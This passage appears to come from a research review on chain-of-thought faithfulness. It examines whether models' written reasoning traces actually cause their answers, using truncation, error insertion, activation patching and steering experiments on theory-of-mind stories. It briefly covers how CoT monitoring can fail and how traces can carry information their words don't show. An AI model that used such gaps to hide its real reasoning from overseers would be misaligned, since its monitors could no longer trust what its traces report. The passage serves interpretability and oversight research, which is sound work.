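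The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues call much of what follows epiphenomenal, meaning it doesn't affect the answer, even though it looks like careful checking. They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on difficult mathematics problems. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

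| Share of numbers changed | Changes after the boundary, full trace kept | Changes before the boundary, rest cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

This comparison is unbalanced. Changes after the boundary leave the first part of the trace intact, which is enough for the answer by itself, while changes before the boundary leave the model with no intact reasoning. A fairer test would keep the full trace in both conditions. Changing the late sentences also changed the answer in 28% of runs, so they seem to have a small effect.

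Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for which the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised its confidence by less than 0.5. That makes sense for locating a boundary, but it removes the questions on which the trace may have been redundant, so their result can't show how often a model needs a trace. And because the prompt stays in place throughout, an answer that settles early shows that the first few sentences are enough when combined with the prompt, but they might not be enough alone.

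### Errors in easy and hard questions

Renee Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, combined cutting with error insertion. They started from questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error in one step, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The model could then ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

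The questions came from GSM8K (maths word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (mostly logic and language puzzles). The table shows how often the model ended up with a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets, both as percentages.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
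| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Jia and Mu conclude that a trace constrains the answer more when the question is hard for the model. The raw BBH figures overstate the effect because the scoring program sometimes counted correct answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% by the paper's labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

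The best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format is always the same. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, one of its easiest subjects, and in 53.7% in "global facts". It also followed changed numbers far more often in BBH's long arithmetic problems (64.5%) than in GSM8K (3.9%).

The type of error can matter more than Jia and Mu's figures imply. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of error. But on the same long arithmetic problems, verbal errors misled Gemma in only 18.6% of cases. On MMLU, confidently stating the wrong answer misled it in 31.0% of cases, while denying a factual claim misled it in 8.5%. Changing "Sophie didn't see the move" to "Sophie saw the move" is much more like denying a fact than confidently stating an answer, so the headline rates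 are a poor guide to how often that change would mislead a model.

It is also hard to tell whether a model ignored an error or corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the continuations that reached the right answer, and it put between 4% and 89% of them in the "ignored" category, depending on its instructions. They therefore base their main claim on the share of wrong answers, which doesn't require this distinction.

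Jia and Mu's closest question to the onion story comes from a BBH task about people who swap coloured balls, which requires tracking who has which ball but not what anyone believes. In one example, they altered a reasoning step so that it gave Alice the blue ball, and the model continued from that step and answered that she had it.

If the pattern extends to theory of mind, the Thinking-RFT model should rely less on its trace for OpenToM's first-order questions, where it is 95% accurate, than for attitude questions, where it is 76% accurate. But the most similar model in the study, the DeepSeek model that learned from a reasoning model, followed few errors in the reasoning on any task.

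As the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell, the rate at which it followed errors rose from 2.7% on MMLU to 5.1% on GSM8K and 16.8% on BBH. This fits Jia and Mu's pattern, although they treat the MMLU result as a reversal of it. But the pattern doesn't predict that the model followed fewer errors at 20% accuracy than Gemma did at 58%. A model's training may therefore matter at least as much as how hard the question is for it.

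### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed sentences from a model's reasoning one at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of removals that changed the answer "necessity". They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including film-review sentiment, news topics, mathematics and medical questions. Necessity was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on film reviews and 74–88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of the six tasks.

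Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if it has low necessity and doesn't improve accuracy. But the necessity measure, like masking one sentence at a time, misses redundant steps. Every sentence of a repetitive trace could have a necessity of zero even if the model took its answer entirely from the trace.

One remedy is to test each step twice, once with the other steps intact and once with them altered too. Basu and Chakraborty credit this design to *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which separates "true-thinking" steps from "decorative" ones by making small changes to the numbers in them. The onion story has no numbers, but one could swap "saw" and "didn't see", or the names of the containers.

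The high figures also need careful interpretation. OpenAI doesn't disclose o4-mini's full traces, so the sentences that Basu and Chakraborty removed must come from the explanation that users see. The result therefore provides little evidence about the model's hidden reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty wrote four sets of 100 artificial questions to find out what makes individual steps matter. The table shows necessity as a percentage.

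| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with one cue | 8 | 3 | 18 | 100 |
| Review with conflicting cues | 28 | 35 | 30 | 99 |
| Several features to combine | 7 | 11 | 35 | 66 |
| Arithmetic in sequence | 18 | 7 | 43 | 98 |

A review with conflicting cues might praise the story and condemn the acting. The first three models' answers depended much more on individual steps for these reviews than for reviews with a single cue. Basu and Chakraborty say that conflicting cues consistently gave these models their highest necessity scores, but GPT-OSS scored higher on two other tasks.

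MiniMax's near-perfect scores are suspicious. Without reasoning, it got only 0–1% of ordinary film reviews right, while guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model can't do the task without its reasoning steps, but a score so far below chance looks more like a failure to give answers the scoring program could read. If removing a sentence from the reasoning sometimes caused the same failure, the measured necessity would be too high.

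None of these tasks is about what a character believes or wants, but an OpenToM attitude question can contain a similar conflict. For example, Grant may be considerate but take away something that Matthew loves. If the result carries over to OpenToM, removing the reasoning step about Matthew's preference should change the answer more often in that story than in one where Grant is inconsiderate and every cue points to "negative".

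### Changing a fact in the prompt or in the trace

When a trace repeats a fact from the prompt, one can change either copy and compare the effects. Jia and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems. They trained a small Gemma 3 model on problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. They then changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each change shifted the distribution of answers. If $D_P$ is the shift from changing the prompt and $D_C$ the shift from changing the trace, their score is

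$$\frac{D_C - D_P}{D_C + D_P}$$

A score of 1 means only the copy in the trace matters, and −1 means only the copy in the prompt matters. If the shifts are 0.3 for the trace and 0.9 for the prompt, the score is −0.5.

The score became increasingly negative as the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Three of four modified training methods kept it near or above zero. One of them, CoT Gradient, lets only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. It also led to more accurate answers than ordinary training when the hints were wrong.

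This matters for the grounding claim because Zhong and colleagues also rewarded correct answers without rewarding anything in the reasoning. Such a reward can evidently teach a model to bypass its trace. However, the arithmetic task offered a shortcut that worked three times in four, whereas Zhong and colleagues' audit found no shortcut in the datasets they chose.

Jia and colleagues also measured the two paths by blocking the answer's attention to the prompt, or to the trace, and recording how much the answer's distribution changed. To validate these measures, they compared two models on science questions with hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%, but blocking the trace changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that the blocking measure is unreliable, and prefer measures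 based on gradients, which ranked Qwen higher.

The blocking measure may not have been wrong. A model can openly mention a hint and still take its answer from the prompt, so the model that discloses hints more often may not be the one that depends more on its trace. The validation used only two models, which is too few to show which measure is better.

### Two stories and two traces

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) intervenes separately on the instructions and the trace, because different causal structures can produce the same observations but different results under intervention. Combining the two interventions gives a crossed design.

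As an illustration, take two versions of the onion story, one in which Sophie leaves before the move and one in which she stays and watches. The model writes a trace for each. The researcher then pairs each story with each trace and asks only for the answer. The right answer is "yes" when she leaves and "no" when she stays. These are some possible results:

| Leaves, own trace | Leaves, trace from "stays" | Stays, trace from "leaves" | Stays, own trace | What the answers imply |
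|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The cue acts through the trace |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The cue acts directly from the story |
| Yes | No | No | No | Both paths matter, and either source can produce "no" |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Both paths matter, and either source can produce "yes" |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The answer depends on neither |

The first four rows are identical when each story keeps its own trace, so only the mismatched pairs can tell them apart.

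Real models give probabilities, so the results will usually fall between these patterns. Suppose the probability of "yes" is as follows:

| | Trace from "leaves" | Trace from "stays" |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie leaves | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Sophie stays | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Let $Y_{s,t}$ be the probability of "yes" for story $s$ with the trace from version $t$, where $L$ means that she leaves and $S$ that she stays. The total effect of her leaving splits into a direct and a mediated part:

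$$Y_{L,L} - Y_{S,S} = \underbrace{(Y_{L,L} - Y_{S,L})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(Y_{S,L} - Y_{S,S})}_{\text{mediated}}$$

With these numbers, 0.90 = 0.25 + 0.65. Holding the other trace fixed instead gives a direct part of 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 and a mediated part of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The two splits differ because the effect of the trace depends on the story it is paired with. Reporting all four probabilities avoids having to choose between the splits.

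*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* measures the effect of changing a detail about a patient in the prompt while keeping the trace written for the original details. Only about 22% of the total effect remained when the detail was a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and about 8% when it was the patient's sex.

A model's internal vectors for the trace depend on the prompt as well as the trace's words, so identical words can carry different information in the two versions. When the experiment held these vectors fixed as well as the words, the direct effect of the thyroxine query was smaller. Some of the query's influence had apparently passed through the vectors without appearing in the trace's words.

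Swapping whole traces also gives the right result for a model that writes the same stock line for both stories. The swap changes nothing, because Sophie's leaving can't affect the answer through a line that is the same in both traces. However, the swap can't identify which sentence matters, and as in the transplant test, it may be the conclusion. Checking this would require a second round with the stated conclusions removed.

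If the grounding claim is right, the mediated part should be large for the Thinking-RFT model and larger than for the untrained model. Testing this would require many pairs of stories and several traces for each version, since a single sampled trace may be unusual.

### When the edit changes the mechanism

In two of the four cells, the trace contradicts the story. This contradiction may cause the model to go back to the story, even if it would normally have relied on the trace. The test would then underestimate the mediated path.

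Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a reaction in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They gave gpt-oss-20b sums of two three-digit numbers and changed one digit in a written step, such as 511 + 30 to 611 + 30. If the model calculates from the text, it should continue with 641. On average, it wrote the number implied by the edit only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the total from one sentence to the next, it copied the edited total about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

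This may mean that the model often doesn't use its written steps. To test another explanation, Kang and colleagues looked at one of the intermediate sums and controlled the model's attention weights while it processed the edited text.

| Attention weights | Model writes the number implied by the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from unedited runs on other sums | 73.3% |
| Copied from edited runs on other sums | 14.7% |

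The third row shows that copying weights produces the effect only when they come from runs without an error. The simple edit seems to have shifted the model's attention away from the altered step, which made the step look less important than it normally is.

The timing of the edit supports this. Kang and colleagues also inserted the altered number at individual layers. When they inserted it in layers 5 to 19, the model usually produced the implied number, but in earlier or later layers it usually produced the original. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency, and that an edit after those layers comes too late for the model to adjust.

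The 73.3% isn't necessarily the model's natural rate of reliance either. Forcing attention into a fixed pattern is also an intervention, and Kang and colleagues cite work showing that interventions can activate pathways a model doesn't ordinarily use. They also studied only addition, and only a few of the other steps showed a similar effect, usually a weaker one. But the onion story is short, and a model can check "Sophie watched the move" against it at least as easily as it can check a sum.

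The reaction also complicates tests that let the model continue after an error. Kang and colleagues read 60 such continuations. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest it reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, either by ignoring its own steps (13.3%) or by adding a step that made the wrong number fit (10.0%). Counting only whether the final answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues proposed, doesn't distinguish open corrections from these unacknowledged ones. Even an open correction doesn't show what the model would have done without the error.

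Resampling, the method used in *Thought Anchors*, can solve part of this problem. Inserted text is a problem when the model would almost never write it at that point. Who wrote it doesn't matter, because a language model given the same prompt and preceding tokens computes the same probabilities for the next token whether it or a researcher wrote those tokens. If the model instead writes 100 traces for the same story, they contain only text that it does write in that context. Only the text differs between runs, so any systematic difference in the answers is an effect of the text.

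But resampling can't produce a trace that the model never writes. If Sophie leaves before the move in all 100 traces, they don't show how the model would answer after a trace in which she stayed. This problem is likely on easy first-order questions, which the Thinking-RFT model nearly always gets right. Traces also differ in many other sentences, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence about Sophie.

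Using the model's own text from a different input doesn't solve this. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that navigate from images, replaces each trace with a fixed one sampled from the model's own outputs. The wording is familiar, but its conclusion is always to turn right, even when the image shows a left turn. The mismatched cells of the onion design have the same problem because, although the model wrote both traces, one of them doesn't fit the story it is paired with.

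Researchers could at least measure the mismatch by computing the probability the model assigns to each trace given each story. They could also write stories in which both traces are plausible, such as one where Sophie is on her way out as Frank picks up the onion. The model might then write on some runs that she saw the move and on others that she missed it, without contradicting the story in either case. But such a story has no clear right answer, and a model may rely more on its trace when the story is ambiguous.

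## How models track state changes and beliefs internally

When researchers edit a story or a trace, the model may react to the edit itself. They can also leave the text unchanged and change the vectors that the model computes from it. Changing a vector can show whether the model used the information in it, while an attention map shows at most which parts of the text the model attended to.

### Activation patching

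In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two slightly different texts, copies a vector from one run into the other at the same layer and the matching token, then lets the model finish. If the answer changes, something in that vector affected it.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to study how models track what characters know. In one example, David fills a bottle with beer, and the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. It answers "unknown", because the story has no Bob. In a second version the first character is Bob, and the model answers "beer". When the researchers copied the vectors for Bob's name from the second run into the first, the first run's answer changed to "beer".

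A patch can also change an answer just by damaging the model's computation. Prakash and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm that the model might be following, worked out what it would answer after each patch, and counted how often the model agreed:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big(M_{\text{patched}}(x_i) = H_{\text{patched}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the language model, $H$ is the proposed algorithm, $x_i$ is a story, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Each experiment used 80 cases. Damage might change a model's answer, but it would seldom produce the specific answer that the algorithm predicts.

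### A restaurant story, step by step

The stories come from CausalToM, a dataset that Prakash and colleagues built for this purpose. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The right answer to what Carla believes the cup contains is "coffee", but for Bob it is "unknown", because nothing in the story suggests that he saw her fill it.

For the question about Carla, the proposed algorithm works like this:

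1. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, next to the label "second drink". It does the same at "beer" for Bob and the bottle. This binds each character to a container and a drink.
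3. Copies of the labels for Carla and the cup also travel from the question to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". Attention heads use them to find the token with matching labels and bring back "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
4. The model then uses "second drink" to find the token with that label and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a reference with the stored information and uses a second copy to find that information later. This suits a model that has to process the whole story before it receives the question.

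One test of the last two steps uses a second story with the order reversed, so that Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle with something else. The correct answer about Carla's cup is now "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the final colon from this run into the original one. If the vector already contains the word, the answer should become "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the *original* story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

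In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", while patches after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. It seems unlikely that patching produced this pattern merely by damaging the model's computation.

Another experiment tested the binding in step 2. The researchers swapped the story's two sentences, then copied the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" from one version onto the same words in the other. Only the labels in these vectors should differ, yet copying them flipped the answer from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

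They also patched the names and containers, where the labels originate. This flipped the answer in layers 20 to 34, but only when they kept the vectors for the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of each label changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same. A patch that doesn't change the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the information.

### Whether one character can see the other

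Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so the right answer about Bob and the cup becomes "coffee". Similarly, the right answer about Sophie becomes "no" if she stays to watch Frank move the onion.

Prakash and colleagues took stories in which one character can't observe the other and patched in vectors from stories in which he or she can. They looked for a change from "unknown" to the drink that the character would have seen. The result depended on where they patched:

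| Tokens patched | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the answer prompt | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two patches worked only when applied together. The researchers explain this as another lookback. By then the model has made two copies of a label for the visibility relation, one in the visibility sentence and one in the question, so patching only one leaves the copies mismatched.

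This lookback may retrieve Carla's label, which would let the model look up what she did and add it to what Bob knows, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this. The patches do show that the model's answer depends on information about who can see whom, which is one of the two kinds of state change the grounding claim covers.

### What the restaurant stories leave out

The same experiments gave similar results on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers chose these three models because each scored above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences. They didn't analyse Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 94.8% without the sentences but only 71.9% with them. Zhong and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model of this size, and the mechanism may work differently or less reliably in that model.

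Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly, so the results describe how these models succeed but not what goes wrong when they fail.

CausalToM is easier than the onion story in several ways. Its text states that Bob can observe Carla, whereas in the onion story a model has to infer from Sophie's exit that she missed the move. The CausalToM instructions also explain that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action. Finally, each container is filled only once, so no character has a false belief, and Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it.

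Prakash and colleagues tested false beliefs with BigToM, an existing dataset. In one story, patching the final token of Llama-3-70B-Instruct between layers 33 and 51 changed the answer from almond milk to oat milk, as the algorithm predicts. But BigToM lacks the matched pairs of stories needed for the full set of experiments, and they call this evidence preliminary. The model also stored the same kind of information along different directions in its vectors for the two datasets, so a patch designed for one may not work on the other.

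Nothing in the algorithm is specific to minds. Looking up a drink by character and container is much like looking up a price by shop and product, and the researchers expect lookbacks to matter for reasoning about a prompt in general. The experiments are strong evidence that these models systematically track who did what. Whether that amounts to theory of mind depends on what else one thinks theory of mind requires.

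### The effect of the word "thinks"

Other models can be sensitive to a cue that has little to do with what a character saw. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on 192 versions of the standard story in which someone moves an object. The main character either watches the move and has a true belief about where the object is, or is absent and has a false one. The model completes a final sentence with the object's start or end location. That sentence says either that the character "thinks" the object is there or that the character "goes to get" it from there.

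The table shows percentage accuracy for three sizes of OLMo 2, a fully open model, at the end of pre-training.

| Story and final sentence | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 69 | 19 | 35 |

With "thinks", the 13B model chose the start location in 94% of the false-belief stories, where that answer is right, but also in 81% of the true-belief stories, where it is wrong. Whether the character saw the move made only a small difference to the model's answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this from ordinary usage, in which people tend to say that Alex *thinks* something when it may not be true and that Alex *knows* it when it is.

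They then looked for the source of the effect inside the 7B Instruct version. They computed the average difference between the model's vectors for "thinks" and "goes to get" sentences, and added it to or subtracted it from the vectors for a new story. To keep the story's own content out of this "think vector", they built it from the other 11 scenarios. The clearest effects came in layers 10 to 12:

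| Story and final sentence | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| True belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little effect | Accuracy rises |

Most of this pattern would follow if adding the vector pushed the model towards the start location and subtracting it pushed the model towards the end location, whatever the character saw. The exception is the fall in accuracy after adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contain "thinks", which Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute to redundancy, since accuracy there was already near its ceiling. They tested the vector on only one model and with only two verbs, and they leave to future work whether it also disturbs answers to factual questions.

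This makes the onion story harder to interpret, because the question is whether Sophie *thinks* the onion is still in its initial location. A model that mostly reacts to the word "thinks" will correctly answer "yes". Its trace may cite Sophie's exit, even though the answer may have come from its reaction to that word.

### Parameters that affect theory-of-mind scores

Vectors differ from one text to the next, but a model's parameters, the numbers that it learned in training, stay the same. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for the parameters that matter most for false-belief tasks. They estimated the importance of parameter $j$ as

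$$F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{ij}^2$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the model's loss on item $i$ with respect to that parameter. A large $F_j$ means that a small change to the parameter should raise the loss a lot. They removed parameters that were also important for ordinary web text, and replaced each of the rest with the average of the other values in its matrix. This changed at most about five parameters in every 100,000.

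The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy before and after the change. The average covers two false-belief tasks and six controls, such as a version with an open container.

| Model | Misleading label | Moved object | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 → 32.0 | 48.0 → 20.0 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87.5 → 96.0 | 68.0 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
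| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 → 25.0 | 42.5 → 12.5 | 66.9 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 10.5 → 13.0 | 38.3 → 38.1 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74.0 → 73.0 | 60.5 → 62.5 | 61.8 → 63.4 |

Changing random parameters had no such effect, so the search found parameters that matter. But the two Instruct models got better at stories with a misleading label, and Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 41% to 17% on the open-container control. Both changes would follow if the model now relied on the label more often, whether or not the character could see inside.

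Wu and colleagues tried 25 mask sizes for each model and reported the one with the largest drop, which exaggerates the effect. But this selection can't fully explain the drops, because the same procedure produced none in Jamba. They attribute the difference to rotary position embedding, a way of representing word order that the other models use and Jamba doesn't. In those models, the masking disrupted how position is handled, which in turn disrupted the attention sinks.

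The damage extended beyond theory of mind. The models that use rotary embedding also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most models' scores fell on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. A press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, describes the patterns as helping models form internal "beliefs". A simpler reading is that a model must track where things are in a text to answer questions about it, including when the text is a false-belief story.

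Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a related technique called functional localisation, which looks for the parts of a model most involved in a given ability. They report evidence that theory of mind is integrated with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words).

### Connecting the mechanism to a written trace

In all three intervention studies, the models answered directly. The CausalToM prompt ends with "Answer:" and asks only for the contents of the container. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities of two location words, even for models with reasoning training. Wu and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank tasks.

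The lookback mechanism therefore shows that models can go directly from story to answer without a trace, at least the three that Prakash and colleagues analysed. But when a trace contains "she did not see it", the model might look back at those words instead of at the story. None of the three studies tested how the mechanism relates to the words of a trace.

Patching could test this. A researcher would write two versions of the onion story, one in which Sophie leaves before the onion is moved and one in which she watches the move, worded so that their tokens line up. The researcher would then run the model on the first version, replacing its vectors for the sentence about Sophie with those from the second. The model would write its reasoning and answer while the prompt still included the sentence in which Sophie leaves.

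| Written step | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "She saw it" | No | The visibility information affects both the trace and the answer |
| "She did not see it" | No | The answer uses the information, but the written step doesn't |
| "She saw it" | Yes | The written step uses the information, but the answer doesn't follow it |
| "She did not see it" | Yes | Neither uses the patched vectors, or another copy of the information was enough |

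In a mixed trace, the model might copy "Sophie left" from the story but still conclude that she knows about the move. This would suggest that its conclusion relies on information other than the cue it mentions.

The first row doesn't show whether the change in the written step caused the change in the answer. One could test this by patching the story's vectors only while the model writes its trace and restoring the originals before it answers, then running a second test with the patch applied only while it answers. If the answer changes in the first test, the influence passed through the trace, whereas a change in the second means the model used the story directly when answering.

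Even the first case needs care, for the same reasons as swapping whole traces. The trace's vectors may contain information that its words don't, but recomputing them from the words and the original story would make "she saw it" contradict that story.

Researchers would first have to find the layers that hold the visibility information in the 7B model that Zhong and colleagues trained. They could then test Zhong and colleagues' claim about training by applying the same patches to the model from before reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning taught the model to ground its reasoning in state changes, the written step should follow the patch more reliably after training, and more of the patch's effect on the answer should pass through that step.

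## From a grounded trace to an explanation of behaviour

Suppose someone runs the crossed test on the Thinking-RFT model and gets the best possible result for the grounding claim. When Sophie's whereabouts change, the trace changes, and the answer follows the trace. The words "Sophie left" then help to produce the answer, but they might still not explain it as they would if a friend gave the same reason, because a text can affect a computation without describing it.

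### Tokens as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helps in the next round, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else understands, and would leave out most of their thinking.

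A language model also adds one token at a time. If $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps and $M$ is the model, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding to the end. Models usually keep the vectors from earlier steps to save time, but these contain nothing that the model couldn't recompute from the text. Levy and colleagues therefore call the text "state", meaning the stored information from which a computation continues.

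Their example is a program that calculates each Catalan number from all the numbers before it in the sequence. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, and then 42, which is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. The earlier numbers are causes of the 42, since changing the 14, for example, would change it. But the list doesn't show the formula, and a program with a different formula could write the same list. Another program might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52. It would work just as well, but anyone who assumed that the written numbers were the ones used in the calculation would misread all of them.

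In the onion story, the model might write "Sophie didn't see the move" and answer "yes" because of that sentence. The sentence still wouldn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have compared the time of her exit with the time of the move, or recognised a familiar plot.

"Sophie left" could also help the model in ways a reader wouldn't assume. The table gives four possibilities and what each predicts after a change. In the middle test, Sophie comes back before the move and watches it in both the story and the trace, so the right answer becomes "no".

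| What "Sophie left" does | Reworded as "Sophie walked out" | Sophie comes back in time | Dots replace the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records a fact about what she could see | Yes | No | May change |
| Marks the story as one in which somebody is wrong | Yes | Yes | May change |
| Acts as the model's own code for an answer | May change | Depends on the code | May change |
| Gives the model more steps before it answers | Yes | No | Yes |

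The last row may look far-fetched, but Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could do the work of a readable trace. The code is less likely here, because the Thinking-RFT model's traces also helped the untrained model a great deal. (The two models share a starting point, so they could in principle share a code.)

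The familiar plot is the most serious alternative to the ordinary reading, and it may have misled Claude in the flower story. A model that follows a familiar plot does rely on the words "Sophie left", in something close to their ordinary sense, but it doesn't use them to work out what Sophie knows.

*State over Tokens* shows that a trace can work without its ordinary meaning, but not that traces usually do. Levy and colleagues state flatly that reasoning tokens aren't a faithful explanation, although the studies they cite find omissions and mismatches in only some traces. They also see reason for optimism, because training on huge amounts of ordinary language may push models to store information in ways that fit what the words mean. An elaborate code would go against that training or need extra computation.

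The argument is also weaker for short stories than for long calculations, because the model can still read the whole story and may not need to store anything from it.

### What readers infer from a trace

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, three of the same researchers (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a trace influence what the model writes later. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 easy maths word problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence, always choosing the most likely next token to avoid random variation. Another language model rated how similar the old and new targets were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the removed sentence as influencing the target if the rating was 2 or less, and as not influencing it if the rating was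 8 or more.

Each of 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than with Qwen3's (20.9%, below chance).

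The test measures an unusual kind of influence. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model begins a different sentence, about what it should find first. A reader looking for the source of the number would pick the sentence that restates the problem. Removing that sentence has no such effect, presumably because the 60 metres are also in the problem itself.

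In another question, the target changes from dividing 16 by 4 to working out 25% of 16 as a decimal, which is the same calculation done another way. Both models solved all 15 problems, and the test didn't check whether any removal would have changed a final answer. So the test shows that people can't predict what a model will write next, which is a narrower failure than being unable to tell what its answer depends on.

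*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to the second question, though its readers are language models. It defines a step's importance as the change in expected reward, such as the chance of a correct final answer, when the trace includes that step. Capable models identified important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained to identify these steps did much better on incorrect responses but remained far from that limit on correct ones. The text evidently contains some information about which steps matter, but this information is hardest to extract from correct traces, which people are most inclined to trust.

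The anchor sentences three students marked for Zhong and colleagues are still a sound standard for what *should* matter, since nothing in the reader study suggests that people are bad at finding the sentences that determine the right answer. But the students' agreement can't show which sentences the model used, just as the 80 readers' agreement didn't.

### People's reports of their own reasons

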